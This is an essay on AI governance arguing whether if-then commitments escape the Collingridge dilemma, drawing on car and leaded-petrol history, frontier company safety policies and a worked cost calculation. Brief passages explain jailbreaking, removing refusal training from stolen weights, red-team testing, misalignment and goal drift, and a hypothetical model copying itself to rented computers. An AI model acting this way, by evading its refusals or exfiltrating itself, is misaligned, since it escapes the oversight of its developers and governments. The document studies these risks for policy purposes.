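# If-Then AI Commitments and the Collingridge Dilemma

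## The dilemma and the commitments offered as an answer to it

The Collingridge dilemma is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, who stated it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A society can change a new technology cheaply while few people depend on it, but at that stage nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, so many people and firms have built on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

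If-then commitments are much newer and come from the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). A company or regulator states in advance that if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, its development or release will wait until certain safeguards are in place. AI companies have published such commitments since 2023. They seem to offer a way out of Collingridge's dilemma because people make the decision early, when it faces few obstacles, and carry it out later, when there is evidence that it is needed.

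### The two halves of the dilemma

Audley Genus and Andy Stirling's critical review of Collingridge's work, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quotes his statement of the problem. A technology is still controllable in its early stages, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. Once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

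The first half of the dilemma is an information problem, and more research on the technology will not necessarily solve it. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, cite Collingridge's explanation that the way a technology develops depends on "a whole bundle of unknown factors". A machine's harms depend partly on how many people use it and what else they change to suit it, and a prototype reveals very little about either. Edward Parson similarly argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that a technology's effects become evident as firms turn it into products and deploy them at scale, and as people and institutions adjust their behaviour around them.

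The second half is a power problem. As a technology spreads, it gathers constituencies with an interest in keeping it. Other technologies come to depend on it too, until the whole arrangement runs, in Liebert and Schmidt's comparison, like a train on a track. Collingridge called this entrenchment. He also had a term for the price of getting out of it: control cost, meaning what it costs to apply a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. According to Genus and Stirling, he looked for the warning signs in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. The signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. (His own remedy, in brief, was to prefer technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct.)

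### How the motor car became hard to change

Parson writes that Collingridge based the dilemma mainly on nuclear power and the major sources of air and water pollution, with a longer look back at the automobile. The car is the easiest of these examples to follow, and documents from the period are enough to reconstruct its history in Britain.

In 1905 a Royal Commission was looking into the motor car laws. *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905), in the trade paper Commercial Motor, printed extracts from a long list of topics compiled by an officer of the motorists' associations. He named dust, which cars threw up in clouds on unsealed roads, as the chief cause of the feeling against the car. The following May, a member of Parliament for a Cheshire seat asked what the government would do for farmers with land along the roads who suffered damage in dry weather (Hansard, 1906). John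 Burns, the minister responsible for local government, replied that he was still receiving resolutions from local bodies in Cheshire and elsewhere, and was passing them to the Royal Commission.

The people in this exchange were being reasonable. Dust was a real harm, the one that a small number of cars on bad roads actually produced, and it could be cured. By 1912 a newspaper article, *The Dust Nuisance*, could treat the quarrel as finished and state the solution as a principle: "The roads must suit the traffic". Road builders had changed the surface so that it no longer broke up, and special taxes on motoring had paid for most of the work. The article compared anyone who still hoped to halt the car to Canute ordering back the tide.

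Fixing the first harm helped entrench the car. The public had rebuilt its roads for cars and now relied on motorists' taxes to pay for them. Habits and rules followed. A review on the website Resilience of a history of the car describes how American car companies promoted the idea of "jaywalking" and got cities to penalise it in their bylaws, which moved responsibility for safety from drivers to pedestrians. It also quotes a 1937 British parliamentary report that recommended propaganda to make people without cars realise how much they owed to motor transport. *Traffic in Towns* (1963), a British government report on what cars were doing to cities, described the car as "a monster of great potential destructiveness" and added in the next sentence, "And yet we love him dearly."

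Leaded petrol followed the same pattern. The European Environment Agency, in its chapter on leaded petrol, traces the observation that lead poisons the nervous system to Dioscorides, a physician in Nero's army. Fuel with lead additives still came into wide use from the 1930s. When Britain turned to unleaded petrol in 1989, about two-thirds of the country's 22 million cars and light commercial vehicles could use it, according to the industry figures in Autocar's *Throwback Thursday 1989*. Of the remaining roughly seven million, some needed modification, and some with older engines could not run on unleaded petrol at all, because lead lubricated their valves and valve seats.

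The power problem therefore has two parts. One is power in the ordinary sense, held by manufacturers with bylaws to promote, a treasury with a reliable tax, and owners fond of their cars. The other is technical and would remain even if all of these people wanted the change, because existing engines would still need lead. The lead case also shows that one half of the dilemma can be solved without the other. Physicians knew lead was poisonous long before leaded gasoline went on sale, but their knowledge did not bring it under control.

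Still, Britain did change its petrol, and Parson uses cases like this to argue against the gloomiest reading of Collingridge. "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first", he writes, and only then start cleaning them up. Yet by his account, industrial democracies had remarkable success over forty years in reducing pollution and other technological risks. He counts this pattern of delayed control as a success only if there are no sudden collapses or irreversible losses along the way. On this reading, the dilemma is that control comes late and is expensive, and how much that matters depends on the harm. A society can survive several decades of dirty exhaust while it debates what to do, but it may not get a chance to correct its mistakes if the harm arrives all at once.

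### What an if-then commitment contains

If-then commitments are meant for harms of the sudden kind. The fullest introduction to them is by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 together with METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer delays release, development or both so that they can be. He thinks the form suits dangers that people can prevent in advance, and suits poorly those that build up over many small incidents. (He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies with such a policy, and that he has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

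A complete commitment has four parts. The trigger is the stated capability, or X, which companies also call a tripwire, a capability threshold or a critical capability level. Tests show whether a model has reached the trigger or is getting close, and those meant to catch it beforehand are called warning tests. The safeguards are the Y, typically security against theft and limits on what users can get the model to do. The delay is the promise to wait if the model is ready before the safeguards are.

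Delaying a model until its safeguards are ready is the expensive part of an if-then commitment, and it is easy to leave out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, gives the example of a model that can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. In response, the developer adds stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. The example doesn't cover what happens if the product is ready before the monitoring is.

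Liebert and Schmidt complain that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late" in the life of a technology. A trigger settles this by making the time to act depend on what a model can do, whatever the date.

### Karnofsky's bioweapons example

Karnofsky discusses one commitment in detail. He wrote it himself so that no company's commercial or legal interests would influence the wording, though it overlaps heavily with what companies had already published.

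Karnofsky begins with the danger that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons. Few people know how to make one, and few of those would want to. One estimate, from testimony to the US Congress, is that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public. An AI model that could advise people as an expert would, answering questions and looking at photographs of the work in progress, would offer that expertise to anyone with access to it. Karnofsky calls this a hypothesis. He acknowledges that experts disagree about how easily one skilled person on a modest budget could make a biological weapon, and that tight controls on materials such as synthetic DNA might stop even someone with expert advice.

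Next comes the trigger. It is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, to the point where that person would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The footnotes supply the figures:

- The person probably has a college education, but no deep expertise or experience in the field.
- The person has a moderate amount of money and time, perhaps $50,000 and six months.
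- A "substantial chance" of success means, for instance, more than 10 percent.

He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic. For reference, he cites estimates that Covid-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and had cost about $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024.

The figures are illustrative, and the trigger is sensitive to each of them. If the novice had a biology degree, or five years instead of six months, a weaker model would be enough to meet the trigger. The same model might fall well short if the required chance of success were raised to one in two. The figures turn a vague worry into a claim that could be true or false of a particular model.

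The commitment requires two safeguards. First, the developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice from it. This is needed because users can "jailbreak" models, that is, find patterns of dialogue that get a model to answer requests it has been trained to refuse. Second, the developer may store the model only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusal training. A developer would still break the commitment if it kept a jailbreak-proof model on a badly secured server or gave the weights away. To check the first safeguard, Karnofsky suggests a red team, a group that tries to extract the dangerous advice and approves the protections only if it can't. For the second, he points to guidelines from RAND, a research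 organisation, on how much security is needed to protect weights from different kinds of thieves.

A developer that cannot meet these requirements must not deploy the model or even store it. The ban on storage gives the developer a reason not to finish training a model it could not keep. Karnofsky therefore says the commitment probably means pausing development once there are warning signs that the trigger is near.

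So everything comes to rest on the tests. The ideal one follows directly from the trigger. Researchers would recruit capable people without expertise, give one group the model and ordinary equipment, give a control group the same things without the model, tell both to make and release a weapon, and count the successes. No one can run that experiment. Karnofsky describes three cheaper substitutes:

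1. Participants attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between humans. This is closest to the ideal, and slow and costly.
2. A human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises one group over a chat channel, while another group works without help. The result reveals nothing directly about any existing model. It does show which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, and it might show that the whole theory of the danger is mistaken.
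3. The model answers questions about chemistry and biology, or helps a person to answer them.

Most tests in 2024 had models answer questions, which is strictly easier than coaching a novice through months of laboratory work. A model that does badly on these tests is therefore probably a long way from the trigger, but one that does well may or may not be near it. Karnofsky's answer is to add a buffer by requiring the safeguards when tests suggest that the trigger is fairly close, without waiting for proof that a model has reached it.

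### Where the form and its name came from

The practice of making if-then commitments is slightly older than the name. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and that September Anthropic published the first company document made up of such commitments, which can be called a scaling policy. The British government's AI Safety Summit included "responsible capability scaling" in its programme that November, and OpenAI published its own policy, marked "Beta", in December. Google DeepMind had also published one by the time Karnofsky wrote in September 2024. The first versions were uneven. Google DeepMind's policy listed triggers and possible safeguards but left the company to match them case by case.

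Karnofsky credits the term to a paper that he identifies only by a link. It is very probably *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers, which first appeared in October 2023 and was published in *Science* in May 2024. The paper urges the major AI companies to say promptly which safety measures they would take if "specific red-line capabilities" turned up in their systems. It calls for these commitments to be detailed and open to independent scrutiny, and presents them as a way to cover the period until regulation is complete. Regulators would draw partly on the best company commitments to set standards for everyone, while governments prepared to license the most capable future systems and, if necessary, halt their development.

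The *Science* paper's release coincided with a second international summit, held in Seoul on May 21 and 22, according to the Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024). According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and 27 nations and the European Union signed a separate ministerial statement.

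The Seoul text that the companies signed has the same four parts as Karnofsky's example. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to assess whether a model had breached them or how close it was to doing so. Each also promised to explain how it would choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds, and what it would do if a model exceeded them, up to not developing or deploying the model at all. Each company was to define its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate".

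### The companies' policies

By December 2025 four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments, and twelve had published policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve as they stood that month. The companies revise these texts often, the promises to pause included, so each description carries that date:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2) pairs each capability threshold with a required standard of safeguards, and its first weapons threshold concerns significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds.
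- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capabilities, and during development as well for those with "Critical" ones.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0) sets critical capability levels for misuse, for the automation of AI research and for misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions.
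- Meta's Frontier AI Framework asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and commits the company to stop development if so and if it cannot mitigate the risk.
- Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework grades each tracked capability from low to critical, using qualitative thresholds for the sake of flexibility.
- Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework requires safeguards once a model crosses a critical capability threshold, but METR lists no condition in it for halting development.
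- xAI's Risk Management Framework relies more than most on numerical scores on benchmarks, and it too lacks a condition for halting development.
- NVIDIA's Frontier AI Risk Assessment has a condition for halting development but no capability thresholds in METR's sense.

The other four come from Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. Together, METR's lists show that only six of the twelve policies have the full if-then form, which combines capability thresholds with conditions for halting both deployment and development. Those six are from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

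Triggers that sound alike can measure different things. Karnofsky's example uses the novice's overall chance of making a weapon. OpenAI measures the difference a model makes compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures the harm it adds compared with a world without generative AI. If novices could already make a weapon with a search engine, the first measure would count that against a model that had contributed nothing, but the other two would not.

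Governments have begun to give if-then commitments legal backing. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that there is always a trigger ahead of the technology.

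Karnofsky does not put his case in Collingridge's terms, so the connection between the two is a reconstruction, though a reasonable one. A company can make an if-then commitment without knowing whether its models will become dangerous. It only has to decide what it would do if they did, and it makes the promise before the dangerous model exists and before any customer depends on it. Deciding early and acting later could avoid both halves of the dilemma, but only if someone can name the right danger beforehand and notice it in time, and the company then keeps its promise even when doing so has become expensive.

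## The argument that deciding in advance escapes the dilemma

Written out as premises, the case for if-then commitments as an answer to Collingridge looks like this:

1. A conditional rule needs no forecast of whether a danger will arrive, or when.
2. People who disagree about the danger can agree on the rule while little is at stake.
3. Someone can name the trigger in advance.
4. Tests can detect the trigger before the harm happens.
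5. Whoever made the promise carries out the response when it falls due.

Therefore control comes late enough to be informed and early enough to work.

The list is a reconstruction from several writers, who supply parts of it, usually without mentioning Collingridge. Some are confident about one part but have doubts about another.

Karnofsky is the clearest example. He writes that adopting a commitment "does not require agreement on whether major AI risks are imminent", and he thinks it could be an "appealing compromise". People who expect the dangerous capability soon can expect important safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away can expect little more than some testing. He is much more guarded about the rest of the argument. He warns that the dangers that get attention today may turn out to be the wrong ones, and that it will probably never be possible to rule out completely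 that a model has reached a trigger. He also doesn't expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run. He still thinks the commitments are worth making, partly because some safeguards, such as protecting model weights from theft, would help against many dangers, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

Seventeen researchers proposed a similar idea that same month in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). Their "blueprint" matches conditions to candidate policy responses. A condition could be a capability, as in Karnofsky's example, or a harm that has already occurred. People who disagree about how likely large-scale AI cyberattacks are might still make progress on what to do about them. The researchers also wanted an early warning system that combined laboratory tests before release with reports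 of misuse afterwards. A commentary in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, pointed out how much the blueprint resembled if-then commitments and called the approach "worldview-agnostic".

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also argue for preparing early for a period in which AI systems take over research and fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They argue that little would be lost by doing much of this preparation even if it turned out to be unnecessary, and they give if-then commitments as an example. Designing and running the tests is an expense, but such commitments need not slow AI development until a model meets the conditions. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare waiting for certainty to shopping for home insurance when there is already smoke in the house.

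In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) criticise government planning for relying on prediction. They say that if-then commitments "partially escape" this reliance because they settle who acts and how without anyone having to predict when action will be needed.

### The evidence dilemma

AI policy has its own version of Collingridge's problem, called the evidence dilemma, in which early measures might prove unnecessary but waiting for stronger evidence might leave society exposed. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributes this dilemma to the speed of AI progress. Some risks can emerge in leaps, as when cheating with AI at schools and universities went from negligible to widespread within a year. The faster a risk emerges, the harder it is to manage by reacting and the more valuable preparation becomes. But while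 the evidence is incomplete, nobody can be sure that the risk will emerge, or that it hasn't already.

The paper describes a possible way to ease the problem: the warning systems and risk frameworks that companies and governments have begun to build. Some of these frameworks call for safeguards when there is new evidence of risk. Others require the developer to produce evidence of safety before releasing a model. The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, because the first kind then allows release, unless it includes a buffer like Karnofsky's, while the second prevents it.

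The evidence dilemma leaves out entrenchment, which Collingridge also described. In that dilemma, late action is dangerous because the harm may arrive before anyone has prepared for it. But a government could have conclusive evidence and plenty of time and still do nothing, as happened for decades with leaded petrol. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat that problem separately in the second edition of the report. They write that market failures and badly designed institutions create poor incentives that "persist even when evidence is available". The first edition warned that early measures might be unnecessary, while the second also warns of "entrenching ineffective interventions", which means that a bad rule can become as hard to remove as a bad technology.

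One response is to look for better evidence sooner. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends transparency and early risk assessment, using methods from fields such as nuclear safety and flight control. These methods include scenario planning, threat modelling, and estimating how likely different failures are.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, doubts that research alone can be quick enough. To manage the risk of AI-assisted weapons, he argues, people would need to know which weapons AI could help with, which kinds of people it could help, how much it could help them, and which safeguards would stop it. Solid answers may be impossible to get until there are AI systems that clearly pose the danger, "at which point the risks may be significant". This is very close to Collingridge's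 information problem. Karnofsky thinks that mature risk management could take decades, and he finds it unappealing either to halt AI development for that long or to leave it unrestricted in the meantime. He proposes instead that companies treat commitments as they treat software, by publishing a rough version early, as a sort of "minimum viable product", and then revising it.

If a company can revise its triggers, choosing the right ones at the first attempt matters less. But its promise also becomes less reliable, because it can relax a trigger that has become inconvenient. Revision is much harder for governments. Karnofsky points out that every change to a law means another political battle, and that creating an agency to write the rules is also hard to reverse. For now he prefers laws that push companies to publish their own practices and submit to audits, but leave the details to the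 companies.

### Google DeepMind's reply

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind address the evidence dilemma in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper on the company's safety plans. For most risks, they favour a strategy they call "observe and mitigate". The developer releases the technology in stages, looks for problems through monitoring and incident reports, and designs stricter safeguards for the problems that occur. This is roughly how Parson says industrial democracies dealt with dirty exhaust. Shah and colleagues also say that premature regulation often backfires, and cite airline deregulation, which they say brought large economic benefits with no loss of safety.

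The strategy does not work for harms big enough to significantly damage humanity, because we cannot risk waiting for one to happen. Shah and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule it out by theoretical analysis. Shah and colleagues accept that precautions against such harms must come before clear evidence, and that some of the research will therefore go into countermeasures that turn out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary.

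To limit that downside, the paper proposes an "intermediate approach" in which the company works now on risks that could result from foreseeable improvements in AI and postpones work on the rest until there is more evidence. The plan covers AI that matches the top one percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence for later.

Another risk it puts off is "goal drift", in which a model's goals change as it reasons and learns during use. Shah and colleagues judged that models in 2025 were far too weak at this kind of learning for the danger to be plausible, and recommended tracking the ability so that researchers would notice if it improved. This is in effect an if-then commitment to do more research if the capability appears. The company's Frontier Safety Framework follows the same pattern for misuse of AI, with safeguards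 instead of research.

Postponing action on a risk is safe only if there is some warning before the risk arrives. For this, the paper relies on an assumption it calls approximate continuity, which is that general AI capabilities should not make large sudden jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Capabilities could still change a lot within a year if the inputs grew quickly. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research and speed it up dramatically, which would leave very little calendar time to react. Safety research would then have to speed up too, with AI doing more of it. They expect that to happen in the near term, because AI can help with tasks common to safety and capabilities research, such as running experiments and building datasets. They say it is hard to predict which would gain more in the longer run.

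### How much forecasting the rule avoids

A conditional rule does avoid one kind of forecast, the estimate of when a danger will arrive and how likely it is. Governments often rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, as well as those with a likelihood below one in 100,000 years. A novel danger from AI could be left out on both grounds simply because nobody knows how to make those estimates. An if-then commitment can cover such a danger without them, though it requires some testing.

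But a conditional rule might not have helped with their main example of failed prediction. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. A pandemic did come, but it was a different disease, which people without symptoms could spread. The planners had been right to worry about a pandemic, but a rule saying "if there is an influenza pandemic, carry out the influenza plan" would have had the same gap. Planners who use conditional rules still have to predict what will happen, even if they no longer have to predict when, which seems a good reason to say that such rules only "partially" escape the dilemma.

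A company also has to consider timing when it builds the safeguards. Karnofsky suggests that a company estimate how many years away the trigger is and staff its security and misuse teams to be ready by then. He cites Anthropic's statement that several teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting its stricter safety standard in time. Shah and colleagues likewise say that developers can prepare safeguards using forecasts of when a model will reach the threshold. So a company can make an if-then commitment without forecasting when the trigger will be reached, but it probably needs a forecast to keep the commitment without a delay.

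If the capability arrives earlier than forecast, the developer has to wait for its safeguards. It can get the dates wrong if it would actually wait, but otherwise it needs good forecasts. The claim that the rule needs no forecast therefore depends heavily on the company carrying out the response.

Governments have to prepare as well. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model copying itself to rented computers. Someone would have to detect this, an agency would have to take charge, and it would need legal powers to shut the computers down. A company's if-then commitment provides for none of these. In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 government capabilities on their list, such as containing a deployed system, against 28 crisis scenarios. They judged that 12 of the 13 would generally need preparation before a crisis. No capability had more than two raters, and the researchers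 call the results tentative, so the finding is little more than a considered guess about lead times.

Every conditional rule also involves a value judgement, because whoever writes it has to decide that the response would do more good than harm if the trigger came. Karnofsky says that whether a commitment is wise depends on the details of the risk, and in his own example he provisionally assumes that the benefits are greater. Those details can change between the promise and the trigger. The same model might be much less dangerous than expected if governments had tightened controls on synthetic DNA by then, or more dangerous if they had relaxed them.

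### An illustration with numbers

A small calculation shows how the premises work together. The figures are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

Suppose a danger has a probability p = 0.2 of being real. Restricting the technology now loses 30 units of value whether or not the danger is real. Waiting loses nothing if the danger is imaginary and 150 units if it is real, for an average of 0.2 × 150 = 30. The two policies have the same expected loss, so someone caught in this dilemma has no reason to prefer either.

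Under a conditional rule, testing costs 2 in every case. Whenever the developer responds, for example by delaying a product and adding security, that costs another 40. The tests give a false alarm in 10 percent of the cases where there is no danger.

Two more quantities determine how well the rule works. Let d be the chance that, if the danger is real, people have named it and detect it in time. Let k be the chance that the developer then carries out the response. The rule works only if both happen, so its chance of working is q = d × k. When it works, the cost is 40 for the response. When it fails, the cost is the full 150. The expected cost is therefore:

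2 + 0.2 × [40q + 150(1 − q)] + 0.8 × 0.1 × 40 = 35.2 − 22q

The last term on the left, 3.2, is the cost of false alarms. The calculation assumes that a timely response prevents all the harm and that developers respond to every false alarm.

If the rule always works, q is 1 and the expected cost is 13.2, less than half the cost of either alternative. Of this, 8 comes from responses that were needed, and the rest from tests and false alarms. This is the most favorable case for the argument, and it explains why people find if-then commitments attractive.

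Now suppose that d is 0.7 and k is 0.5. Then q is 0.35 and the expected cost is 27.5, so the saving compared with restricting or waiting falls from 16.8 to 2.5. The rule breaks even when q is about 0.24, which happens if d and k are both slightly under one half. At lower values of q, the rule is worse than both alternatives, because society pays for the tests and false alarms and usually suffers the harm anyway.

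The information problem still affects d, because early in the life of a technology people may write triggers for the wrong dangers, or have tests that miss the right ones. The power problem still affects k. By the time a model reaches the trigger, the developer may have customers waiting, investors to satisfy and competitors close behind, which all make it harder to stop. So k may well fall as the stakes grow. A company would find it harder to delay its main source of income than a research prototype, even if the promise is worded the same way.

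Even when the decision is made early, entrenchment can also raise the cost of the response itself, which is what Collingridge meant by control cost. The calculation holds this cost at 40. If it rose to 100 by the time the trigger arrived, even a rule that always worked would have an expected cost of 2 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.08 × 100 = 30, the same as restricting at the start or doing nothing.

### Whether people who disagree would accept the rule

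The same figures can test whether a conditional rule suits people with different views of the danger. In the table, the costs stay the same and only the probability that someone assigns to the danger changes.

| Probability of danger | Restrict now | Wait | Rule that always works | Rule that works 35% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 | 3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| 20% | 30 | 30 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| 50% | 30 | 75 | 24 | 59.8 |

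If the rule always works, it has the lowest expected loss for anyone who puts the probability of danger between about 5 and 67 percent. That very wide range of opinion supports Karnofsky's description of a compromise. If the rule works only 35 percent of the time, the range shrinks to between about 14 and 22 percent. People with lower estimates would rather wait, and people with higher estimates would rather restrict now. Other losses would give other ranges, but in general, the less reliable the rule is, the fewer people it can bring together. People may also disagree about how reliable it is.

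The sceptic in the first row would rather wait even if the rule worked perfectly, because someone who is sure there is no danger still expects the burden of tests and the occasional false alarm. MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that the commitment need not slow anything down while its conditions are unmet, but in practice developers have to act before they know whether a model meets them. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the models had triggered a warning test or because the companies could not rule out a dangerous capability. A sceptic could reasonably object to safeguards against a danger that no one had shown to exist, though a worried person would call them sensible caution.

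Karnofsky concedes that the framework probably won't be cautious enough for some people who think the risks are huge and close. In the table, someone who puts the danger at 50 percent would accept the rule instead of immediate restriction only if the rule worked about nine times in ten.

A separate argument for deciding early concerns interests more than beliefs. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that some agreements are possible only behind what philosophers call a veil of ignorance, while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the power and resources that superintelligence brings to a 20 percent chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. The argument applies less well to commitments by AI companies, because the leading developers already know that they are the ones who would have to stop. They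 still don't know which of them would reach the trigger first, or how much money would be at stake at that point.

So far, developers seem to agree most easily to rules that leave the difficult parts undecided. Sixteen developers signed the Seoul commitments, which let them set their own thresholds, but only six of the twelve policies METR compared had the full if-then form. Mengesha and colleagues add that the published thresholds differ substantially and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

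Agreement on legislation was harder to reach. California's Senate Bill 1047, according to a commentary in Transformer, would have required developers to write if-then commitments and keep them, without dictating their content. Many of the people calling for evidence-based policy opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. People also objected to other parts of the bill, so the veto was not necessarily a rejection of conditional rules. The commentary supported requiring commitments but leaving their content to developers. It argued that companies under competitive pressure would ignore promises that nobody enforced, but that too little was known about dangerous capabilities to write particular triggers into law. Waiting for a model to cross a tripwire before starting on legislation might add another two years of delay.

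Part of the dispute is about when the evidence must be available. Bommasani and colleagues say that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risk should meet a high standard. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticizes such demands and quotes that sentence alongside the investor Martin Casado's view that new regulation should wait until people understand the marginal risks of AI. Whether a conditional rule can meet the high standard depends on when the standard applies. If it applies when a model reaches the trigger, it fits an if-then commitment well, and Bommasani and colleagues' own blueprint seems to support this reading. If it applies when lawmakers pass the rule, the advantage of deciding early disappears, because the evidence to justify the rule does not exist yet.

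People can sign the same rule and still disagree about the risk. A sceptic may accept a burdensome response because they expect never to have to make it. If a test then shows that a model has reached the trigger, the sceptic can conclude either that they were wrong about the danger or that the test is wrong, and the second conclusion is much easier to accept because it spares them the response. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disputes over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations. They suggest that governments could begin with preparations that are useful on almost any view of the risk, such as deciding which agency would lead in each kind of crisis. They add that their method does not settle when a government should pay for more specialised preparations, so somebody would still have to choose the triggers.

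## Whether the dangers can be named in advance

The people who choose the triggers have to know what to look for. If British motorists had made an if-then commitment in 1905, it would probably have been about dust, because that was the harm people complained about. It is unlikely to have mentioned lead in the exhaust or city centres rebuilt around traffic.

How hard it is to write an if-then commitment for a danger depends on how much people know about it. They face risk when they know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them, as an insurer can with house fires. They face uncertainty when they know the outcomes but can't soundly estimate the probabilities. They face ignorance when they don't know all the possible outcomes. An if-then commitment works well under uncertainty because it doesn't require a forecast of whether or when the event will happen. Ignorance is harder to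 handle because people can't write an "if" for something they haven't thought of.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes policymakers as working under "deep uncertainty". Two of its examples show that an AI capability can be surprising either because of when it arrives or because of what it is. OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Earlier models had managed 2 percent, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to resist AI for several years. Only the timing was a surprise, since anyone could have written a trigger about solving hard mathematics problems. With GPT-3, in 2020, the capability itself was the surprise. The model was built much like its predecessors but was larger, and it could learn a new task from a few demonstrations. A list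 of triggers drawn up the year before could easily have left that out.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute uses the term "technological horizon" for the limit of foresight. The futures inside it are those that people can reasonably understand from what they know now about AI systems and the society that will use them. Forecasters need both kinds of knowledge, because guesses about a purely hypothetical machine, or a society with quite different institutions, have very little to constrain them. The essay then discusses whether truly transformative AI is inside the horizon at all.

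Ignorance also limits d, the chance that people have named a danger and will detect it in time. If half of the total danger comes from sources that nobody has listed, d cannot exceed 0.5, however good the tests are.

### Parson's easy and hard cases

Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* helps to show which dangers people tend to foresee. He reviews forty years of managing environmental and safety risks and asks whether people knew enough about each risk to act, and whether they had the means. He finds three kinds of risk that societies have handled well and three that they have handled badly, though he doesn't claim that the six are complete or sharply separate.

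Societies have been good at controlling new technologies that do harm in familiar ways. A new type of engine still burns fuel, so chemists can measure its emissions and trace where they go. Most of the big successes are of this kind. Advocates of control often fail at first, but as emissions grow, they can more easily show that the harm is worth controlling.

They have also done well with some complex systems that could fail catastrophically, such as airlines and nuclear power stations. Serious accidents are rare and have tangled causes, so knowledge is poor. But control is strong, because there are few sites, competent organisations run them, and almost everyone accepts the need for several layers of protection. Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma at its worst. Parson answers by comparing deaths from nuclear power and coal. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979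 exposed the public to so little radiation that no deaths are projected. Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people soon after the accident, and about 4,000 more are projected to die early from cancer. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. He adds that the risks from nuclear waste and from the diversion of material to weapons are still unresolved.

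The third success, about which Parson is less confident, is the handling of scientific research that might itself cause a catastrophe. When biologists began to combine DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, some experts feared that a modified organism could spread out of control. Researchers observed a moratorium while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Public funding gave governments leverage over the work, and the researchers were a small community that could settle the matter through debate. No disaster followed, but nobody had been able to establish how large the danger was, and he allows that the scientists may have been lucky.

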